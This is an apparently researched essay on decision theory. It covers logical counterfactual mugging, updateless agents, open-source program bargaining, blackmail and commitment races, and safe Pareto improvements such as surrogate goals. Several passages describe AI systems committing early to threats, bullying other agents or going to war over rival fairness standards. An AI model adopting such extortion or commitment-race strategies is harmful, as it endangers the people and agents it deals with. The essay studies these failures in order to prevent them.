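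A tossed coin could have landed the other way, but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd, so the reward branch is logically impossible. You could also have calculated the digit without Omega's help, whereas you can't work out how a fair coin will land just by thinking harder.

Omega now has to predict what you would do in an impossible situation. Suppose the game uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and the agent runs this code:

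```
if is_odd(pi_digit(10001)): pay $100
```

The digit is odd, so Omega needs to know whether the agent would pay if it were even. Running the unaltered code gives "pay", but this only shows what the agent does when the digit is odd. Nesov's Omega replaces the code's test for an odd digit with "false" and runs the altered code. The altered code doesn't pay, so the agent gets no reward.

This alteration is easy because the agent calculates the digit in one visible place. A real program might calculate it in several places, or in a disguised form. Someone replying to Nesov concluded that the agent's code alone doesn't determine what it would do if the digit were even, because the answer depends on what Omega chooses to alter. The answer is definite if Omega asks only what the agent would do when told that the digit is even, because Omega can run the unaltered code on that message. But an agent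 that checks the digit itself will discover that the message is false, as a commenter pointed out under *should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a 2012 post on the same problem.

Bob could take advantage of this. Suppose an even digit selects the dilemma and an odd one selects the division. When the digit is odd, Alice's program simulates Bob's in the dilemma. Bob's program calculates the digit, determines that nobody is playing the dilemma, and cooperates at no cost. When the digit is even, Bob's program calculates that too and defects. If Alice's program relies on its simulation, Bob averages $350 and Alice $200, the same amounts as if she had never charged for defection.

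*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes the same trick against Omega. An agent that already knows the digit can adopt a policy of paying only when its evidence contradicts what it knows, so it pays in Omega's hypothetical but never in reality. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter every calculation from which the agent could recover the digit, which for a capable agent might include most of mathematics. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because an agent's reward can depend on whether Omega finds and alters those calculations.

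### Giving a value to an impossible branch

If the digit is odd, the statements "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because the condition they share is false. Omega therefore can't use logic alone to decide which to believe.

A commenter on the 2012 post suggested choosing the statement with the shorter proof. This works when the digit is hard to calculate and the agent's code is simple, because the shortest proof then follows the code from "even" to "pay". If the digit is easy to calculate, the shortest proof may just show that the digit is odd. Either statement follows from that, so the rule can't be used to tell what the agent would do.

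*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses two more general methods, one based on graphs and the other on searching for proofs. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) approaches the problem through an agent that designs its successor. An agent too weak to calculate the digit should pay, while one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 seems right to refuse. But if the weak agent designs the strong one, it will want its successor to pay, and also to calculate the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it.

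The workshop's solution was to give the successor a "logical prior", which spreads probability over mathematical theories that its creator couldn't rule out. One theory might add "the billionth digit of pi is even" to the usual axioms, and another might add "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of them is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, but its absurd conclusions may need long proofs. The agent therefore samples proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length. It estimates the chance that running program B would produce utility u as

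P(u | B) = P(proof shows "if I run B, utility is u") / P(proof shows "if I run B, utility is" some value)

and then runs the program with the highest expected utility. Because it chooses a program instead of an immediate action, it can choose one that pays Omega whatever the digit is but calculates the digit before an ordinary bet. The result still depends on which theories the designer includes and how much weight each receives.

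Two parties can face the same difficulty when they bargain. In a puzzle of Dai's, an agent that wants only paperclips controls the universe because of the value of a digit of pi. It can make either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been different, an agent that wants only staples would have been in control, with a choice between 10^10 staples and 10^20 paperclips. Before either agent knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing that whichever had control would make what the other wanted, since each would then have had an even chance of getting 10^20 of the items it wanted instead of 10^10. But now that the digit is known, if the paperclip agent made staples, it would be doing so for the sake of an impossible world.

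Dai gives the problem a practical form in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Two parties who are building an AI together can decide now how much weight it gives to each of their goals, or let it set the weights later, when it knows more. Weights fixed now will probably look wrong once the relevant facts are known. If the parties wait, those facts may leave one of them with no reason to share.

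### What logical inductors supply

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price in dollars is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can keep making money without risking large losses. If no efficient strategy can predict the parity of distant digits, the prices of statements about that parity should settle near 50 cents.

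That gives the agent reasonable odds for a logical coin, but to make a decision it also needs values for its actions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the market may give absurd values to actions the agent never takes. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and a wealthy trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The agent believes the price and takes the $5. The bet was conditional on taking the $10, so it is void, and the trader can repeat it next time.

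The agent could correct such prices by occasionally acting at random, but random acts can be disastrous, and the agent can learn the wrong lesson from them. If a Predictor pays the agent a large sum for being likely to take $5 instead of $10, then when the agent randomly takes the $10, it gets $5 more and the prediction doesn't change. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time, and the Predictor stops paying.

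The same post identifies a second gap, which directly affects counterfactual mugging. Dai's updateless agent evaluates policies by the probabilities it started with. A logical inductor has no fixed starting distribution, because its early probabilities are rough guesses that may be inconsistent with one another. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to get one from an inductor that starts without axioms. The resulting agent was uncertain about which mathematical theory it was in, but it lacked the uncertainty about the results of calculations that logical counterfactual mugging requires.

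Abram Demski offered a partial remedy in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs its inductor briefly and uses the early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and applies the policy to the later prices to select an action. If the early stage is too short to reveal the digit, the agent chooses a policy of paying and follows it even after calculating the digit.

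It is difficult to decide when the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses too early, its probabilities may be nonsense, and if it chooses too late, it may already know the digit. Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it offers no principle for setting the time. *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives the example of a logical coin that depends on whether a large number is prime. Simple tests can quickly rule out many numbers, and it is unclear which of these tests the agent should ignore.

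The timing is less delicate when the reward is large. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy until the probability of the reward branch falls below 1/101, so the agent can learn a good deal about the digit and still choose to pay. Alice and Bob have a much narrower margin. If p is the current probability of the dilemma and the charge stays at $200, Bob's program should cooperate only while

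(1 − p) × $200 > p × $100

which means while p is below two-thirds. A quick calculation that made the dilemma 70% likely would be enough to make it defect.

### Learning a fact and depending on it

In 2024, Martín Soto, who had worked on this problem with Demski, argued that no general method can remove the conflict. An agent has a reason to learn a digit of pi because knowing it may help in other decisions. But if the agent's response to Omega depends on the digit, it will refuse to pay when the digit is even and lose the reward it could have had if the digit were odd. For every fact it might learn, the agent has to weigh the benefit of using the fact against the benefit of acting independently of it.

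Soto argues that if an agent learned everything and then decided what to use, that decision would depend on what it had learned. An agent that knows the digit is even can see that using this knowledge saves $100, so it will use it. If its rule for setting facts aside instead doesn't depend on what the facts are, the agent has chosen its response in advance and is therefore updateless.

Choosing in advance works well when the agent can foresee how it will use a fact. Suppose a program expects to meet Omega and also to enter a quiz that pays $300 for naming the parity of the same digit. Guessing earns $150 on average, while calculating the digit earns $300. The program can calculate the digit for the quiz and still pay Omega, so it gets the full benefit of both. Soto accepts this and gives a similar example about a television quiz, but he is concerned that agents usually don't know which situations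 they will meet or which facts will matter in them.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. Such an agent responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted, so it can know that the digit is even and still pay. He allowed one exception, in which another agent deliberately punishes it for having learned something, and he expected the punisher to lose by doing so.

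Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and conceded that he had in places caricatured them as afraid of information. He answered that the question is which information their actions should depend on. Letting its actions depend on more information helps an agent respond better in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones. An agent must use its initial beliefs to judge which situations are more likely, and agents with different initial beliefs may choose policies that conflict.

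*Doubts about Updatelessness* has an example in which some dependence helps. An agent will face a counterfactual mugging on a random bit, where it may pay $1 if the bit is 0 and can receive $2 if the bit is 1. Beforehand, it may look at a second bit that matches the first 75% of the time. If it ignores the second bit and always pays, it averages 50 cents. If it pays only when the second bit is 1, it averages

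0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

This assumes that Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines the first bit being 0. If Omega instead imagines both bits being 0, an agent that refuses whenever the second bit is 0 never gets the reward. It still pays $1 in the one case in eight where the second bit is 1 and the first is 0, so it loses 12.5 cents on average. The agent should therefore use any information that Omega holds fixed and choose its policy before using the rest.

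Yudkowsky is right that knowledge need not harm an agent that has chosen its policy well. But in this example, the agent can choose well only if it knows how Omega constructs the hypothetical. Soto accepted that an agent's initial beliefs could allow for their own gaps and that this would help, but he thought the agent would still have to commit long before it knew enough to be confident. He thought it more realistic for a slow-learning part of the agent to choose the policies and occasionally revise them. Such an agent might pay Omega for a long time and then stop.

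*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results matter to the weak agent that writes a strong one, because the weak agent needs some assurance that its successor will keep paying.

### Updating on calculations but not observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays when Omega tosses an ordinary coin, because it learns the result by observation.

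In logical counterfactual mugging, though, it refuses to pay once it has calculated that the digit is even. If a digit selected Alice and Bob's game, a program of this kind would cooperate in the dilemma only if it couldn't calculate the digit. On a faster computer, it would calculate that the digit had selected the dilemma, and it would defect. If Alice's program predicted this correctly, the extra computing power would lower Bob's average payoff from $300 to $250.

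The commenter accepted this loss, expecting such cases to be rare, and added that an agent that foresaw one could bind itself before doing the calculation, for instance by building another agent to act for it. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, so it might choose a bad one.

He also doubted that anyone can sharply separate calculation from observation, though he allowed that the difficulty might not matter in practice. A commenter on the 2012 post had given the example of a safe that contains some fact about the world and whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who doesn't know what is in the safe lacks both an observation and a calculation. The commenter who proposed the compromise thought the line was clear enough, since an agent can treat whatever it works out internally as calculation. Under that rule,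 however, an agent that calculates a digit of pi would update on it, while one that reads the same digit in a table would not.

Soto's other objection was that some agents might not follow the rule, and might exploit those that do. This seems the most serious objection in bargaining. Alice and Bob can avoid the problem of the digit by tossing a physical coin, but what Bob's program will do is also a mathematical fact, which Alice's program learns by calculation. If Alice's program calculates that Bob's program will never offer more than $300, and updates on this, it accepts the $300, because refusing would gain it nothing. Bob then has no reason to write a program that offers more.

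### When each game depends on the other

In the original bargaining game, only the division is open-source, so it can depend on the dilemma but not the other way round. If both games are open-source, each can depend on the other. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program:

```
def dilemma_move(counterpart):
    if counterpart.division_demand(my_code) == 500:
        return cooperate
    return defect

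def division_demand(counterpart):
    if counterpart.dilemma_move(my_code) == cooperate:
        return 500
    return 700
```

Alice's program chooses her move in the dilemma by running Bob's program in the division. Bob's program then runs hers in the dilemma, which runs his in the division again, and the process never ends.

Alice cooperates exactly when Bob would demand $500, and Bob demands $500 exactly when Alice would cooperate, so either both are true or neither is. The same goes for Bob's cooperation and Alice's demand, so the code is consistent with four results. The table assumes a fair coin and that the players get nothing if their demands add up to more than $1,000.

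| Alice cooperates and Bob demands $500 | Bob cooperates and Alice demands $500 | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $300 | $300 |
| Yes | No | −$50 | $100 |
| No | Yes | $100 | −$50 |
| No | No | $0 | $0 |

The programmers could avoid this loop by making each program's move in the dilemma depend only on the other's move in the dilemma, as FairBot's does. The division could then depend on the dilemma, but the dilemma would not depend on the division. If they keep the loop, they need a way to resolve it.

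One way is random stopping, as in GroundedFairBot. If each function has a 1% chance, each time it runs, of returning "cooperate" or "$500" without looking at the other program, every earlier step copies that answer and both players average $300. If the functions returned "defect" or "$700" when they stopped, the earlier steps would copy that instead and both players would get nothing.

Random stopping is less reliable with the earlier function `my_share`, which checks how both programs would have acted in the dilemma. Each call starts two simulations, so the process can keep branching, as it can with three players. If every function independently stops with probability 1%, a simulation that begins in the dilemma has only about a 2% chance of finishing. To be sure of finishing, the programs would need to stop with probability at least 29% at each step, or use a shared limit on simulation depth.

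Proof search can also resolve this circular dependence. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other would demand $500, and demands $500 if and only if it can prove that the other would cooperate. Let K be the statement "Alice's program cooperates and Bob's demands $500". If K is provable, each program can find the proof it needs, so K is true. Löb's theorem then implies that K is provable. The same argument covers Bob's cooperation and Alice's demand, so both programs choose the friendly actions.

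The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each program is friendly unless it can prove that the other would be hostile, both end up hostile, as two CupodBots do. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* concludes that a program can't leave prediction to a neutral module when several predictions would be self-fulfilling. It proposes giving the module a ranked list of acceptable results.

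Some loops have no consistent result. Suppose Bob's program cooperates exactly when Alice's would demand $700, while hers demands $500 exactly when his would cooperate. Whatever they do, at least one program breaks its rule. If each program searches for a proof that the other will meet its condition, both searches fail, so Bob's program defects and Alice's demands $700. With a 1% chance of stopping on a friendly answer at each step, Bob's program cooperates about half the time.

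The methods also work less well when the authors prefer different answers. Return to the original loop, but suppose Alice's program returns a friendly answer when it stops at random and Bob's returns a hostile one. If a and b are their chances of stopping at each step, Alice's program cooperates in the dilemma with probability

a / (a + b − ab)

When she and Bob each have a 1% chance of answering without looking at the other, she cooperates about half the time. If Bob raises his chance to 9%, she cooperates only about 10% of the time. The program more likely to answer without looking has more influence over the result.

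## Threats and races to commit first

A program that other programs can predict may use that fact to extract money as well as to encourage cooperation. The earlier function `my_share` charges Bob $200 if his program would have defected and Alice's would not. Suppose Alice deletes the second condition and submits a program that would keep her own $100 in the dilemma. In the division, it still leaves Bob $500 if his program would have put money in and $300 if it wouldn't. If Bob's program will accept $300, then with a fair coin he averages

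0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $500 = $200

by giving in and putting money in the machine, and

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $300 = $150

by refusing. When he gives in, Alice averages $350. Without any charges both programs would defect, and each player would average $250. The $200 charge that made cooperation worthwhile for Bob now makes him pay $100 and get nothing for it.

### Blackmail based on a prediction

The researcher who threatens a trading program with a virus, in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, uses the same structure. The demand is for $100 million, and each side loses $150 million if the program refuses. If the program pays with probability q, a researcher who releases the virus can expect

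q × $100 million − (1 − q) × $150 million

which is positive only if q is above 0.6. The researcher in the example is averse to risk, and so needs q to be higher still.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case called evidential blackmail, in which the researcher harms nobody. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher, who is honest, finds out whether there is a scandal and sends a letter to request $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the letter.

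An evidential agent that updates on the letter will pay, because given the letter, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. A program that would pay receives the letter 99.6% of the time, while one that would refuse receives it only when the scandal is real. The table shows the average result of each policy with a perfect Predictor.

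| Problem | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $0 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | −$100 million | $0 |
| Evidential blackmail | −$100.2 million | −$0.6 million |

An updateless agent pays Omega and refuses the researcher because it picks the policy with the higher average payoff in each case. In counterfactual mugging, a coin flip determines whether Omega asks for money, and an agent willing to pay gets $10,000 if the coin lands the other way. In the blackmail case, the agent's own policy determines whether the threat arrives, and being willing to pay earns nothing in any other branch. A causal agent that updates refuses Omega and pays the researcher.

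An updateless agent won't refuse every blackmailer, though. Let a be the probability that the researcher releases the virus against a program that would pay, and b the probability against one that would refuse. Refusing is the better policy when

b × $150 million < a × $100 million

so b must be less than two-thirds of a. If the researcher releases the virus against 90% of payers and 10% of refusers, payers lose $90 million on average and refusers $15 million. If the researcher would release it against everyone, the best policy is to pay.

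### Telling a demand from a threat

Alice wants her program to resist blackmail without treating every hard bargain as blackmail. One test is whether the other side would act the same way if she couldn't respond. The researcher fails this test, since releasing a virus against a program that can't pay would cost the researcher $150 million and gain nothing. A shopkeeper who won't sell below cost passes, because selling at a loss is a bad idea with any customer.

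Alice fails this test too. If Bob's program could not respond to her policy, she would accept its offer of $500, because refusing would gain her nothing. The same is true of a responder who turns down $1 out of $1,000. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that accepting an unfair offer only some of the time leaves both players worse off than always accepting it, so doing so counts as a threat unless the definition of a threat already refers to fairness. Anyone who attaches a condition to a trade is making a threat under a definition this broad.

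*Extortion and trade negotiations* proposes that a threat is extortion if it would leave the other side worse off than a default. Negotiators constantly threaten to walk away, but this isn't extortion because it only returns the other side to where it would have been without a deal. By this test, the virus is clearly extortion, but rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game is not, as long as the default is that nobody gets any money.

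But if the default is an equal split, Alice is, by demanding $700, threatening to leave Bob with $200 less than he would otherwise get. Evidential blackmail is also missed, because the letter doesn't affect whether there is a scandal and the researcher never threatens to cause one.

A third test compares Bob's average before the toss with what it would be if Alice couldn't make conditional demands. Omega passes, since its offer is worth $4,950 to someone who would pay. The researcher fails in both blackmail cases. If both programs would otherwise defect, Alice's original rule passes because it raises Bob's average from $250 to $300, and the altered rule fails because it lowers his average to $200. This test seems the best of the three, but it also depends on a baseline. If Alice's program would have cooperated anyway and split the money equally, Bob could have averaged $350 by defecting,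 and he can describe her charge as a threat that costs him $50. The players can't settle who is threatening whom until they agree on what each could expect without the demand.

### Chicken and the race to commit

Even players who mean only to defend themselves may gain by binding themselves early. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs, here with Alice's first:

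| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

In a game of chicken, if Alice throws her steering wheel out the window and Bob sees it, his best response is to swerve. Bob would therefore like to throw his out first. Daniel Kokotajlo named this kind of contest in *The Commitment Races problem* in 2019. He was concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat they believe.

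Suppose that a driver who hasn't made a commitment will swerve. Let r be the probability, in Alice's view, that Bob has already committed himself to daring. Her expected payoffs are

- **If she commits to daring:** 5(1 − r) − 9r = 5 − 14r
- **If she doesn't:** 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r

Committing is better when r, the chance that the other player has committed, is below 1/6, and the same is true for Bob. If both players estimate r to be below 1/6, both commit and they crash. At r = 10%, for example, each expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from holding back, so both commit and each gets −9.

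More thought might correct these estimates, but it can also leave a driver worse off. If Alice studies Bob long enough to learn that he has committed, she will swerve, and if Bob expects her to find out, he has more reason to commit. She may therefore prefer to commit while she still knows little about him. As Kokotajlo stresses, "first" here doesn't refer to clock time, because the driver whose choice depends on the other's commitment loses even if that driver chose earlier.

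People rarely ruin each other this way, partly because they find it hard to commit themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to the threat. A program can commit by changing its own code, and others can check that it has. It may also have less reason than a person to worry about its reputation.

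### Two programs with high demands

Alice and Bob's division can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each can fix a demand of D dollars, where D is more than $500, or stay flexible. Two flexible programs split the $1,000 equally, a flexible program accepts whatever a committed one leaves, and two committed programs get nothing. If r is again the probability that the other side has committed, fixing the demand is better when

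D(1 − r) > $500(1 − r) + ($1,000 − D)r

which simplifies to r < (D − 500) / 500. For a demand of $600, that is 20%, and for $700 it is 40%. Larger demands make commitment attractive even when deadlock is more likely, because a flexible program gets so little if the other has already committed.

Making the demands conditional doesn't remove the danger. Suppose Alice's program demands $700 from any program that would have defected in the dilemma. Bob thinks charging for a game nobody played is bullying, so his program demands $700 from any program that does this. His program would also have defected. Each author sees their own rule as defensive. In the division branch, the two demands add up to $1,400 and neither program lowers its demand. With a fair coin, Alice averages −$50 and Bob $100, when both could have had $300. Kokotajlo gives a similar example in which two AI systems each resolve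 to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and they go to war when they meet years later.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar clash in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). Two systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so each can lock in its demand before discovering that the other has done the same.

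One proposal is to give every commitment a waiting period, after which its maker confirms or withdraws it based on what others have decided. Alice and Bob could then notice that their demands clash and withdraw them. The author acknowledges that waiting periods could start new races over the confirmations.

### Whether capable agents would avoid such races

Martín Soto argued that agents can't escape the conflict between learning a fact and acting independently of it, and in 2024 he doubted that greater intelligence would solve this problem. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. He also thought it less than 50% likely that they could agree on efficient deals as soon as they met, without falling into races, though he considered this one of the likelier outcomes he listed. He argued that as a system learns more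 about game theory, so do the systems it has to deal with, so the problem gets harder as the system gets better at solving it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. An unfair demand earns no more than a fair one against an agent that uses probabilistic rejection, no matter how early the demander commits to it, so there is no reason to race.

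The payoffs in Chicken determine how many such people it would take. Suppose a share g of drivers will dare against anyone who has committed to daring but will swerve otherwise, and the rest always swerve. Committing is then worth 5 − 14g and not committing is worth 3, so racing to commit is the worse choice once g is above 1/7. A program that paid slightly less than 60% of the time would also deter the blackmailer in Soares and Fallenstein's case, if the blackmailer cared only about the average payoff. If someone released the virus by mistake, that program would lose about $120 million on average, compared with $150 million for a program that never pays.

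Yudkowsky's answer works only if the other side knows about the policy before committing. CLR's agenda raises this objection against a critic who expected smart agents to solve the problem easily. Bob would be foolish to threaten Alice once he knows that she won't reward threats, but he may have committed when he expected her to give in. A committed bully can also make the reverse argument, that Alice should have adjusted her idea of fairness to fit his commitment once she saw it. She then loses 10 points every time she dares instead of swerving, which is worthwhile only if it discourages enough future bullies.

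Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle all this well. He was less confident that the AI systems people build would be like that, particularly early on. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, wasn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's response to one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't derive it from first principles either, and had been describing properties that a solution should have.

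The incentive to race to commit first seems weaker than the simple Chicken calculation suggests, because some people resist bullying even when doing so leaves them worse off. But the same calculation shows that a few wrong beliefs are enough to cause a crash.

### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for agents to commit early while allowing for possibilities they haven't thought of. It distinguishes being unsure about a possibility from never having conceived of it. An updateless agent handles uncertainty through its initial probabilities, but it has assigned no probability to a possibility it has never conceived of.

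In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a Predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the Predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the Predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal Predictor dares only if Alice would respond by swerving, so her best policy is to dare whatever happens. Only after the Predictor dares does it occur to her that it might be crazy and dare regardless.

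A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy, and crashes if the Predictor is crazy. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to a crazy Predictor at the start, had it thought of one, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If that probability is c, always daring is worth −10c and swerving when the Predictor dares is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if c is above 1/10. This differs from ordinary updating because she treats the Predictor's move only as a reminder of a possibility she had left out, and not as evidence that the Predictor is crazy.

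But a normal Predictor can exploit her. It foresees that daring will make her think of crazy Predictors and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define a second version that doesn't revise its policy when doing so would let others exploit it this way. In this example, that version always dares and loses 10 whenever the Predictor is crazy. They show that in general no agent can both follow the best policy by its revised probabilities and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first version, which seems right when a crash is so much worse than swerving.

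Their remedy assumes that the agent has sound principles for assigning the new probabilities, but they don't specify those principles. If Alice splits the probability equally between normal and crazy Predictors, c is one half and she swerves. If she considers how such Predictors come to exist, she may decide that crazy ones are rare and keep daring. The idea is still under development. Abram Demski published a defence of it in August 2024 and last edited LessWrong's reference page on it, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, in May 2026. The page describes the aim as changing some probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

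### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

Another remedy reduces the damage when bargaining fails, without changing how the parties bargain. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this example to illustrate a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the idea its general form in 2022.

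The words "however they would have bargained" matter because the outcome of a game like Chicken may be unknown. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play. Alice and Bob might not agree to a coin toss either, since each may expect to be the one who dares while the other swerves.

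Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by building a second game with the same structure and better payoffs. In one of their examples, Bob has a third option in Chicken, to concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0 whatever she does. He would never choose it, because swerving is always better for him. But the two of them can make use of it by agreement. They sign a contract to play a "token" version of Chicken on paper, then act and pay each other according to the result:

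| Result | Ordinary Chicken | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Alice dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only Alice dares on paper, for example, Bob concedes in the real game and Alice pays him 3 of her 8. If both dare on paper, they choose at random between a real crash and both swerving, with odds that give each an average payoff of −2.

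Each payoff in the token game is half the old one plus 2.5. Alice should therefore still dare exactly when she thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that Bob will. Neither has gained or lost bargaining power, but they lose 7 fewer points in a clash.

This works only if Alice and Bob can make a binding contract and will play the two games the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes the second condition for games that have the same structure and no options that a player would always reject. This assumption is plausible for programs that respond only to payoffs, but less so for people, who may be bolder when a crash would be less harmful.

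Without the option to concede, every result in this version of Chicken except a crash gives the players 6 in total, so the contract has nothing extra to share out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside bettor. Alice and Bob could do the same when they divide their $1,000. They agree that if their demands clash, they will take the money anyway and give all of it to whoever holds a certain ticket. A clash still leaves both of them with nothing, so neither has a reason to change their demand. Then they sell the ticket. A buyer who thinks a clash has a 10% chance might pay up to $100, which Alice and Bob share and keep whether or not their demands clash.

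The players must not make any other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must not be able to influence the players, and the price has to stay secret until they have finished, because it would reveal how likely the buyer thought a clash was. If the buyer considers every reasonable result possible, this method works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary.

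Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and found that contracts with payments made improvements of this kind far more common and larger than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since more money could move between them. The players then face their original disagreement again, though with less at stake.

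In DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation method, programs fall back on a better result when their usual strategies clash. This method faces the same difficulty, because two programs that propose different fallbacks gain nothing. Each program therefore announces a set of results it would accept, and an efficient one is chosen from the overlap. In the meeting example, each assistant might accept its owner's favourite slot and anything no better than that slot for either owner. The third slot is then in both sets.

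A program that always included the third slot in its set might get that slot when it could have had its favourite. Each program therefore lets its set depend on the other's code, and adds the third slot only against programs that would otherwise leave it with less. The guarantee relies on the assumption that no program responds to this addition by withdrawing a better offer.

### Substitute threats

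The earliest idea of this kind was meant to limit the harm from blackmail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" the next year. The agent adopts an extra goal that it cares about as much as the original one, so that blackmailers will threaten the extra goal instead. For example, the trading program's owner might make it care as much about keeping a meaningless file as about preventing a market crash. If the researcher then carries out a threat, he deletes the file and nobody loses money.

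*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes methods for getting language-model agents to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The other party has to believe that the agent will respond this way. It has less reason to object to this than to a commitment never to give in, because this leaves it no worse off.

It could also invite more threats. Carrying out the original threat would cost the researcher $150 million, but deleting a file is free, so threatening to delete one would be worth trying even for a small chance of payment. CLR's agenda addresses this by having the agent give in to a substitute threat only as often as it would to an equally cheap original threat. Our trading program refuses the virus threat to deter it, so it would have to be at least as firm about the file.

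CLR's agenda raises the same worry about all safe Pareto improvements. If Alice knows that a clash will do little harm, she may demand more from the start, and Bob may then refuse to take part. He would want assurance that she is demanding no more than she would have without the arrangement. Surrogate goals are meant to remedy premature commitment, but they may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

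### Dividing the gains as if nobody could make threats

Agents could also agree to share gains in a way that doesn't reward the power to do harm. Some well-known solutions do reward it, including the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive". *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains this value using an imagined contest in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. If two players can pay each other, the first receives (T + D)/2 and the second (T − D)/2, where T is the most they could earn together and D is the first player's lead in that contest.

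In the blackmail case, T is zero because the best joint result is that nobody releases the virus. The virus would cost both sides $150 million, so it gives the researcher no lead, and the researcher's CoCo value is zero. If it cost the researcher only $50 million, the lead would be $100 million and the program would have to pay the researcher $50 million. Under this solution, anyone who expects to bargain has a reason to invest in ways of hurting others more than themselves.

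A later proposal, the ROSE value, removes much of this incentive. Under it, a theorem shows that giving players buttons that destroy utility does not change anyone's payoff, however powerful the buttons are and even if only one player's button works. Some conditional threats remained a problem. According to a later comment, a replacement provably avoids this problem, but much work remains. Any such solution also assumes that the parties accept it as their standard, and it does not by itself restrain a party that has committed to a larger demand.

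Ignoring threats can also remove leverage that seems legitimate. One reader considered a baker who has already baked a loaf and will throw it away if the customer doesn't buy it. Refusing to sell would now only destroy value, so by the reader's calculation the ROSE value gives the baker one cent, too little to stay in business. The reader proposed bargaining before the baking, when the ingredients still cost $1 and the baker can decline to buy them. The customer would then agree to pay $1.01. If she has only an even chance of wanting bread, she can agree to pay $2.02 on the days she wants it and nothing on the others. The higher price partly covers the chance that she would not have wanted the loaf, under terms that made sense before she knew whether she would.
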